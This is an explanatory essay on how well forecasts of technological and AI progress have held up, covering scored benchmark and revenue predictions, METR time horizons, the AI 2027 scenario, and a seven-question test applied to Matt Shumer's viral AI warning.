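Suppose the true ceiling is 1,000 and the first three measurements are 10, 19.8 and 38.8. With perfect data, the formula gives the correct ceiling. The table shows how a 1% error in the last measurement changes the estimate, both for these points and for three later points on the same curve.

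| Measurements | Ceiling if the last one is 1% too low | With perfect data | Ceiling if the last one is 1% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 19.8, 38.8 | 490 | 1,000 | none |
| 393, 564, 721 | 950 | 1,000 | 1,060 |

In the early data, the quantity multiplies by 1.98 in the first interval and by 1.96 in the second. That 1% difference is the only sign of a ceiling. A 1% error in the data can double the difference, which halves the estimated ceiling, or erase it, which makes growth appear unlimited. In the later data, growth has slowed so much that the same error hardly matters. Official figures are rarely accurate to 1%. For example, SolarPower Europe and the IEA differ by about 5% on how much solar the world installed in 2025.

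To find a technology's limit early, a forecaster has to look beyond the past trend, to physics or the size of the market. Even good theory can give the wrong limit. For example, physicists took a 1957 theory to mean that superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, could not work above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). By 1988 they had found some that worked at about 125 kelvin.

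### How often does progress jump?

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. It called a jump substantial if it delivered at least ten years of progress at once, large if it delivered at least a hundred, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point departed from it. It found 88 substantial jumps, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from the ten events already mentioned, since one event can cause jumps in several trends.

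Jumps were much more common in some kinds of measure than in others. These counts include jumps that were not robust:

| What the trend measures | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A physical quantity, such as the brightness of a light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
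| Anything else, such as the number of books printed | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The groups are small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a rich or determined builder can push one feature far beyond the record by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War, fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous known record was about one mile. But it was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels quickly. Grace suspects that such a gun had been possible for some time but nobody had wanted one.

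The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, increased the speed of sending a short message by as much as about 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Some famous breakthroughs produced no jump in the measures AI Impacts checked. Penicillin didn't cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, and the ratings of chess programs rose without a sudden jump from 1984 to 2018.

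Nuclear weapons and the new superconductors are the clearest cases in which a scientific discovery led to the jump. In several cases, Grace thinks the more basic change was in the rate of progress. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and then began to rise by 5.7. After the printing press arrived in Europe, the number of books produced doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. Extrapolating the old trends would have missed these changes too, but they took years to have their full effect, so people had time to notice that the rate had changed.

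On average, each trend had a large, robust jump about once per thousand years. The base rate for a particular measure leaping a century ahead within the next ten years is therefore roughly 1%, and probably lower, given how AI Impacts chose its trends. Predicting such a leap requires specific evidence that a past trend cannot supply, such as a newly discovered physical effect or a threshold that a fast-growing rival is about to cross. Predicting that a long-established trend will continue for another ten years requires much less evidence.

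A steady trend can produce many of the changes that people experience as sudden. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival to solar panels that costs a third as much in 2013 and never gets cheaper. Panels that fall in price by about 10% a year should catch up after 11 years, and buyers may then switch quickly. The date is uncertain, but the forecast still gives useful warning to anyone planning a power station. By Farmer and Lafond's method, the chance that panels are cheaper than the rival is 10% after five years, 50% after 11 and 78% after 20.

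Watching costs in this way may also work better than looking for exciting science. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* picked as breakthroughs and judged these forecasts poor. The paper suggests paying more attention to how technologies become affordable, often through decades of rapid improvement in components such as computer chips.

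## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Since 2021, forecasters have made enough dated predictions about AI for researchers to start scoring them. Most forecasters expected AI's test scores and revenue to grow more slowly than they did. Predictions that AI would soon replace a profession or change everyday work have more often been too early. The record is still short, since most forecasts that have come due looked no more than three years ahead. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found too few results to check how reliable the probabilities in longer forecasts are.

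### The first contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up a contest to predict the best AI scores on four *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test problems. The contestants were professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind, and each benchmark carried a $5,000 prize pool. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared their forecasts for 30 June 2022 with the results:

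| Benchmark | Skill | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | multiple-choice exams, from school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | recognising pictures altered to fool software | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were far outside the range that the contestants had thought likely. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express, but that doesn't explain the whole error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without this limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

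Google published the 50.3% result on the day of the deadline. If it had waited a day, the contestants' forecasts for 2022 would have looked much more accurate, but their longer-term forecasts would have been just as wrong. They had expected a score slightly above 50% in June 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly high.

Researchers design new benchmarks to be hard for existing systems, so a low first score is weak evidence that scores will stay low. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested using progress on older benchmarks as a base rate, and mentioned one where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

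Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. For MATH, he listed possible improvements, such as larger models and more training on mathematical text, and estimated how much each would add. The MATH score reached 69.6%, slightly below his central forecast, and the MMLU score was slightly above his central forecast for that benchmark. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranks him about level with the crowd on Metaculus and ahead of the Hypermind forecasters, who again did badly on MMLU. Two questions are too few to prove much, but he had an explanation for the growth as well as a trend line. His main error was to forget that larger models would also train on more data.

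### Superforecasters and experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much broader test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

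| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, these ratios would multiply to a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But improvements in the same language models produced all four results, so the true ratio is much smaller.

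The superforecasters' forecasts were too low partly because some of them had missed the news that Google's model had just raised the MATH score from 7% to 50%. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the score would exceed 55% by 2024. They raised their forecasts in later stages, but not enough.

The same people overestimated progress in clean technology. In 2024, a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on clean technology. Over all 38 questions,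 the two groups were about equally accurate.

Both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours such rules. On the four AI questions, however, a forecast of no change would have failed badly. The median of the whole group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

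Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. Those who expected AI to endanger humanity this century were about as accurate as those who didn't. The next questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will agree by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

### A good year for forecasters

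Forecasters did much better on 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped score it. During the survey, OpenAI announced a model, o3, that changed some of the starting scores.

| Benchmark | Score at the start (after o3) | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
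|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human reference) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the medians were almost exact, one was 7 points too high, and the other two were 13 and 20 points too low. Some forecasters who underestimated the Cybench score had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

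These forecasters expected unusually fast AI progress. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The half who expected this sooner predicted benchmark results no more accurately than the rest. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, made her forecasts about a week before the o3 announcement. She writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

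The respondents did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents multiplied the starting figure by two or three, while revenue grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

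They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. But they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

### The METR time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Unlike a percentage score, it has no maximum. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the record, then 4 hours 49 minutes by Claude Opus 4.5, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. If the record had kept doubling every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, it would have reached about 16 hours in a year, so she was already predicting faster growth. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by early March she thought her forecast was too low.

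METR also publishes a stricter measure, the length of tasks that a system completes 80% of the time. Todd reports that most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. His own forecast was six hours, which still looked about right in October.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate AI research, also had to shorten its estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 raises growth over a year from about 4.5-fold to eightfold.

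The forecasters use the trend to predict when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo used to think this would require a time horizon of three years (on the 80% measure), but he lowered that to one year. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, which brings his forecast forward by about six months at his new rate of one doubling every four months. His previous rate was one every 5.5 months, so the faster rate shortens the time needed for ten doublings by 15 months.

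By August the group thought this method had "huge weaknesses" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be. People also disagree about whether the doublings will keep getting faster. The group now prefers to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

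### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

In October 2026 Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had been too cautious. Superforecasters and the public had been furthest behind and AI experts less so, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what the leaders promised within six months usually arrived in six to 18. These are some of the forecasts he scored:

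| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contests | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

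Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both benchmarks. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

"Almost everyone" is too strong, though. In the winter of 2024–25, the median respondent to the AI Digest survey correctly predicted 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Todd forecast 32% for a year after that, even though he made his forecast in August 2025, when he had at least seven months' more evidence. The two surveys may have counted different test runs, but the AI Digest respondents as a group clearly did not underestimate progress on that benchmark.

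Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he has a stake in the answer. In March 2025 he argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype, so a finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress helps his case. He made only five formal predictions himself, and he underestimated progress in both cases where the result fell outside his stated range. In his favour, he reports his own mistakes, and the results of the 2022 tournament also suggest that forecasters underestimated progress, on questions he had no part in choosing.

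### A famous open problem

The largest errors concerned mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, they thought AI would take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with million-dollar prizes. In December 2024, a further survey of more than 1,000 researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054.

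Other forecasters expected it sooner. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. By mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. The Metaculus question also requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, so its date should be later than a forecast for the panel's question.

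In May 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models disproved a conjecture that had been open for 80 years, as The Washington Post reported. In September OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came about 28 years earlier than the researchers' median forecast. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

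A median of 2054 means the researchers thought a date after 2026 was more likely than not, but it doesn't rule out their giving 2026 some chance. Todd's forecast is easier to judge, because he gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's success is weak evidence of skill, because it is one correct bold forecast picked out afterwards.

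### Two scenarios

Kokotajlo forecasts by writing a story one year at a time, starting from the present and basing his guess about each year on the one before. A long story will certainly contain errors, but writing it makes him notice steps that are more or less plausible than he had assumed.

Daniel Kokotajlo's first forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", dates from August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026) discusses it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He foresaw that chatbots would bring in substantial revenue in 2023, that America would restrict China's access to chips, and that by 2025 companies would be making models work for longer on each answer as well as making them bigger. He also expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026 but not yet to affect economic growth.

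He wrongly predicted that a flood of AI propaganda would split the internet into ideological camps. He thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but new factories were late. He also expected AI agents to learn from playing games, but companies trained them on programming, mathematics and web research.

The essay is well known partly because so much of it came true, so we can't use it to judge how accurate such stories usually are. Its successor, "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a fairer test because it was famous before anyone could check its predictions. In the story, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and far exceeds human ability by the end of that year.

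In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 by comparing how fast each quantity had moved with the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). For example, the scenario had the leading company's value rise from $300 billion to $500 billion in about two months, but OpenAI took about six, roughly a third of the predicted pace. Software repair also improved more slowly than predicted, with a best SWE-bench score of 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

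They estimated that overall progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. The figure rises to 75% if every prediction counts equally, because seven of the fifteen concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model, but at 66% of the pace in the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. In a later note, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75%, using data up to July 2026.

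At 65% of the scenario's pace, a year of its events takes about 18 months. That is a small error for a story that many readers dismissed as science fiction, but its authors chose the measures and did the grading. Their expected dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, so they had not simply become more confident over time.

In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to three times as fast), and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. From those figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the story. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. That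 forecast depends heavily on a single rough estimate of progress at Anthropic.

Another bold forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", predicted AGI by 2027. An outside review, *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, four as still undecided, and one as clearly wrong. The wrong one was that openly available models would fall behind.

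### Why test scores outran the forecasts

Many forecasters, including Todd, allowed for progress slowing back towards its pre-2024 trend. This kind of caution usually works, as the success of the no-change rule in the 2022 tournament shows. It fails when the trend has changed, and it is hard to tell from a year or two of data whether that has happened or progress was just fast by chance.

Benchmarks can also mislead forecasters. Sarma and colleagues note that leading ones often *saturate* within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score close to the maximum. Researchers then write harder tests, on which scores start low again, so a forecaster who looks only at the new test underestimates what the systems can do. Forecasters can also overestimate progress when scores are near the maximum. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected SWE-bench scores to rise quickly towards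 90%, but the scores stopped at 81%.

Surveys of researchers also lack stable definitions. The median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Yet the 2023 respondents put the full automation of all occupations in 2116. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions.

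### Predictions that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because software would soon read scans better than they could. Ten years later, the American College of Radiology called a staff shortage the profession's biggest challenge (Hamel and Zanini, 2026, *Closing the AI Hype Gap*). Finding abnormalities on scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so software that does it well won't necessarily replace radiologists.

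Company leaders have also forecast advances that did not arrive on time. By August, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, had graded five well-known forecasts. It graded one as correct, the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal. It graded Hinton's as wrong, along with three forecasts for 2025. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had forecast that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human, and OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce.

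The site picks the most prominent predictions, so one in five is not a base rate for AI forecasts in general. The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, has graded all 69 of its own year-ahead predictions from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 (48%) as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Arthur C. Clarke and Kahn and Wiener had similar success rates when predicting decades ahead.

Some of the verdicts are debatable. The site marks Altman's forecast about agents as a miss, but Lifland and Kokotajlo, judging the same 2025 products, think "AI 2027" was fairly accurate in saying that coding agents would work more like employees that year. Altman also wrote in early 2025 that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but nobody can score that claim because it has no date.

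### Ability, usefulness and the economy

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total output or employment by now, and so far they have been right. Kokotajlo in 2021 and Todd in 2025 agreed with them. Hamel and Zanini cite a 2026 review by the International Center for Law and Economics, which concluded that most datasets show little evidence that AI has caused job losses or lowered wages across the economy. Hamel and Zanini also doubt that AI will ever destroy jobs on a large scale, but data up to 2026 can't establish that it won't.

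One reason for the gap is that benchmarks consist of tidy tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI observes that RE-Bench gives quick feedback on one problem at a time, whereas real AI research can involve many parallel projects and millions of lines of code. A system can therefore do very well on RE-Bench without being able to automate AI research.

Cotra's predictions for 2026 show how uneven progress can be. In January she gave AI an 80% chance of completing each of five tasks and a 20% chance of completing each of five harder ones. In August she scored these predictions with help from two AI models and found that AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad, where several systems got perfect marks. It had perhaps also produced enough original mathematics for a top journal, which was one of her 20% tasks. But she could find no documented case of an AI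 organising a child's birthday party, and a wedding for 100 guests was clearly beyond it. Planned Obsolescence estimates that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI is becoming more impressive at the rate optimists expect, but more useful at the slower rate sceptics expect. The main evidence against this is revenue, because customers pay for AI that is useful to them. Even the bullish respondents to the AI Digest survey guessed only about half the actual revenue.

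AI companies' revenue can grow quickly while their effect on the economy is still small. The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July 2026 is about 0.3% of American output. Two more years of growth at the 2025 rate would take it to about 7%. Revenue is a rough measure of economic effect, because customers may gain more or less than they pay, and growth that fast seldom lasts. But the effect would look negligible in 2026 even if the growth were going to last, so the accurate forecasts of small effects are weak evidence that the effects will stay small.

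## What separates a credible warning from hype?

A warning of rapid change is credible when something measurable is growing, people understand why, and nothing is likely to stop it before it has the predicted effect. Hype usually meets only some of these conditions. For example, a product may really be improving fast, while the claim that it will transform an industry rests on the seller's enthusiasm. Of the seven questions below, four cover a trend's growth rate, mechanism, limits and brakes, and the other three cover consequences, sources and predictions.

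### Seven questions

These questions combine lessons from past outbreaks and technologies, but they have not been validated. Nobody has tried them on a set of warnings chosen in advance. They are based partly on COVID-19 and Ebola, so fitting those cases is only weak evidence that they work.

1. *Has a measured quantity grown steadily over several doublings?* Find the raw numbers and count the doublings, which is log₂(latest/first). COVID-19 cases outside China rose from 78 to about 3,700 in the 30 days to 27 February 2020, or 5.6 doublings. Check whether the method of counting changed along the way. Be wary of extending a trend further ahead than the record goes back, because a small error in the estimated rate then does more damage than ordinary bad luck.

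2. *Is the mechanism known?* Someone should be able to explain why having more of the thing today produces more tomorrow. Infected people infect others, and a factory that has made many solar panels learns to make the next ones more cheaply. A good explanation also predicts something besides the curve, such as where growth will be slow. If the next step needs an idea that nobody has had yet, the past trend is much weaker evidence.

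3. *How much room is left before a limit?* Take the limit from outside the curve, from the number of people who can catch a disease, the size of a market or the laws of physics. The doublings left are log₂(limit/latest). On 27 February 2020, cases outside China were 21 doublings short of the world's population, and about 14 would have been enough to infect one person in a hundred.

4. *What could slow it, and is that happening?* Work out how strong each brake would have to be, then look for it in the newest data. For Ebola in Liberia, isolating about half of the patients would have stopped the growth. A brake that people merely hope for counts for little, but one that already shows in the figures counts for a lot.

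5. *Does growth in the measured quantity lead to the claimed effect?* Write out the steps between the two and estimate the chance of each. Four independent steps that are each 80% likely have only a 41% chance of all happening. In 2009 swine flu infections spread as forecast, but far fewer people died than officials had feared.

6. *Do independent sources agree, including some with nothing to gain?* Trace each source back to its data, and ask what it would have said if the warning were false. A salesman praises his product either way, so his praise has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A company that plays down its own product is more informative.

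7. *Does the warning make dated predictions that anyone can check early?* The date should be soon, but at least two doublings away. If a quantity has just gone from 100 to 200, one more doubling time takes it to 400, while a straight line takes it to 300, and poor data can hide the gap. After two doubling times the figures are 800 and 400.

Counting the yes answers would be a mistake, because the answers overlap and one clear "no" can outweigh several of them. Anyone who knows the mechanism, for example, can usually say something about the limits. The questions also miss true jumps, such as nuclear weapons, which had no measured growth before them.

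In 1965 the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that something causes a disease, among them a plausible mechanism and agreement between separate studies. He warned that none of the nine was conclusive or indispensable, and the same caution applies to judging warnings about technology. A more rigorous tool for AI may be on the way. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, plan to turn their ranking of AI agents into an early warning system. It would show when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They consider that level of capability necessary for a large effect, but not always sufficient.

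The table applies the seven questions to four earlier cases. Some of the answers benefit from hindsight. For instance, the district figures for Ebola did not become public until two months after the forecast.

| | COVID-19, late February 2020 | Ebola, September 2014 | Solar power, 2010 | Green hydrogen, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth? | Yes | In national totals, but not within districts | Yes, for decades | No, mostly plans |
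| Known mechanism? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Room left? | A great deal | Less than it seemed | A great deal | A great deal |
| Brakes working? | Mainly in China | Yes, in Liberia | Not much | Yes, high costs |
| Leads to the effect? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if costs kept falling | Only if costs fell a long way |
| Independent agreement? | Yes | Yes, among modellers | No, official scenarios disagreed | Yes, but it was wrong |
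| Early dated predictions? | Yes, and roughly right | Yes, but only right two weeks ahead | Yes, and too cautious | Yes, and too optimistic |

The warning about Ebola looks nearly as credible as the one about COVID-19. The main difference is that checks on Ebola's spread were already working. Agreement among experts was a poor guide to both solar power and hydrogen. Official scenarios missed the growth of solar power, while specialists and superforecasters both expected hydrogen to become cheap much sooner than it did.

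### "Something Big Is Happening"

On 9 February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, posted an essay on X under that title. It opens in February 2020, when a few people were worried about a virus overseas and most others thought them odd. He believes AI is now at the same stage of something "much, much bigger than Covid". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has made the same comparison. The post had over 75 million views within days, though Om Malik (2026), in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future*, doubts that many viewers read all of it.

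Shumer's main evidence is his own work. In the version he adapted for *Fortune*, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), he says he is no longer needed for the technical part of his job. He describes an app in plain English and leaves his computer for four hours, while the AI writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through it and fixes what it judges unsatisfactory. He says the result is usually perfect. He also mentions the managing partner of a large law firm, who spends hours a day using AI and finds it noticeably better every couple of months.

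The full essay adds METR's time horizons, which measure how long a software task AI can complete. According to SeanZoR's summary in *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), the essay says these horizons double every seven months, possibly shortening to four, and predicts that AI will work alone for days within a year, for weeks within two and on month-long projects within three. Doubling every seven months from the November 2025 record of 4 hours 49 minutes roughly matches those predictions, giving 16 hours after one year, 52 after two and 170 after three, which is about a month of full-time work.

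Another of the essay's figures doesn't fit a doubling time of seven months. The essay puts the time horizon at about ten minutes a year before it reached nearly five hours. That increase takes almost five doublings, or one every two and a half months. At seven months each, they would take nearly three years.

The essay's last main piece of evidence is that AI has begun to help build AI. OpenAI reported that its programmers used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug that model's training. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought that in one or two years AI might be able to build its successor without human help.

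Shumer concludes from all this that what happened to programmers will happen to lawyers, accountants, doctors and anyone else who works at a screen. He repeats Amodei's forecast that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he thinks AI could be capable of such disruption by the end of 2026.

### Is the growth real, and how long can it last?

Shumer's claim about the measured trend is well supported. METR's time horizon doubled about ten times between 2019 and 2025, a longer record of growth than COVID-19 had outside China when the warnings became urgent. Growth may have sped up, since *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at three or four months.

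Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI companies, called the essay "weaponized hype". Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, objects that it doesn't mention METR's standard of success, which is completing a task half the time, or that the tasks are all about software. The first omission affects the level of the trend more than its growth. At a success rate of 80% the tasks are shorter, but the curve keeps its exponential shape, as Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, explains. The second is more serious, because fast growth in programming ability can't by itself establish fast growth in legal or medical ability. (Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the benchmark is too badly designed to serve as a guide to AI progress at all.)

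In *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues for extending the trend. He compares people who dismissed ChatGPT in 2022 to beachgoers who carry on as normal after the sea suddenly draws back, and he says people keep underestimating AI because of "exponential blindness". His example is the paper in which Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's figures and expected growth to flatten. He says OpenAI and Anthropic effectively debunked it the day it appeared by releasing new models.

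That verdict was premature because METR had not yet measured those models, but Anthropic's model did turn out to be well above the curve. Its result shows that the paper put the ceiling too low, but not that the ceiling is far away. Still, most of the scored forecasts since 2021 were too low, which supports Hammond on test results.

A limit to growth undermines a warning only if growth reaches it before the harm is done. John Coogan, who hosts a technology talk show, dislikes the comparison between AI and COVID-19 because COVID-19 cases followed a logistic curve and eventually levelled off, by his estimate after about a billion people had reported infections (Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*). But getting from 3,700 cases to a billion takes 18 doublings, so knowing about that limit in February 2020 would not have been reassuring.

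Coogan sees plenty of room for AI to grow because it uses less than 1% of the energy people use, but that share could rise quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). If AI's energy use grew as fast from a starting share of 1%, it would equal a third of all the energy people now use after three years, and all of it in less than four. The limit is further away than this, because the true share may be well below 1% and chips are becoming more efficient, but energy could still slow AI within years rather than generations.

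The mechanism is only partly understood, but part of it helps explain why programming came first. Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*, points out that a computer can check code automatically. Bad code fails to run or fails its tests, so companies can train AI on millions of attempts without a person marking them. He notes that there are "no compilers for law" and no quick tests for a medical treatment plan. If he is right, AI should improve fastest wherever a machine can check the answer. The record since then mostly fits, as AI has made great progress in mathematics and much less in tasks such as organising a child's birthday party.

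### From test scores to jobs

Pavón objects in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that AI, unlike a virus, has to get past markets, regulators, purchasing departments and the habits of large organisations before it can spread. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made a fuller version of this argument in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will depend on how people deploy it, as with earlier technologies, and will therefore be gradual even if the models keep improving fast. They still think AI is important, and compare it with electricity.

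"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides AI's development and spread into four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners first used electricity as a replacement for the steam engine, which worked badly. The large gains took about forty years, and came when owners realised they could send power anywhere in the building and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. Narayanan expects adaptation to AI to take decades too, and thinks it has hardly begun even in software.

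Some of the evidence on use supports them. Nearly a year after the first "thinking" models came out, hardly any ChatGPT users were choosing these more capable models, and use grew only when OpenAI began switching people to them automatically. Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* put the share of working hours spent using generative AI at 0.5% to 3.5%. A later estimate for the end of 2025 is higher but still small, at 5.7% of work tasks.

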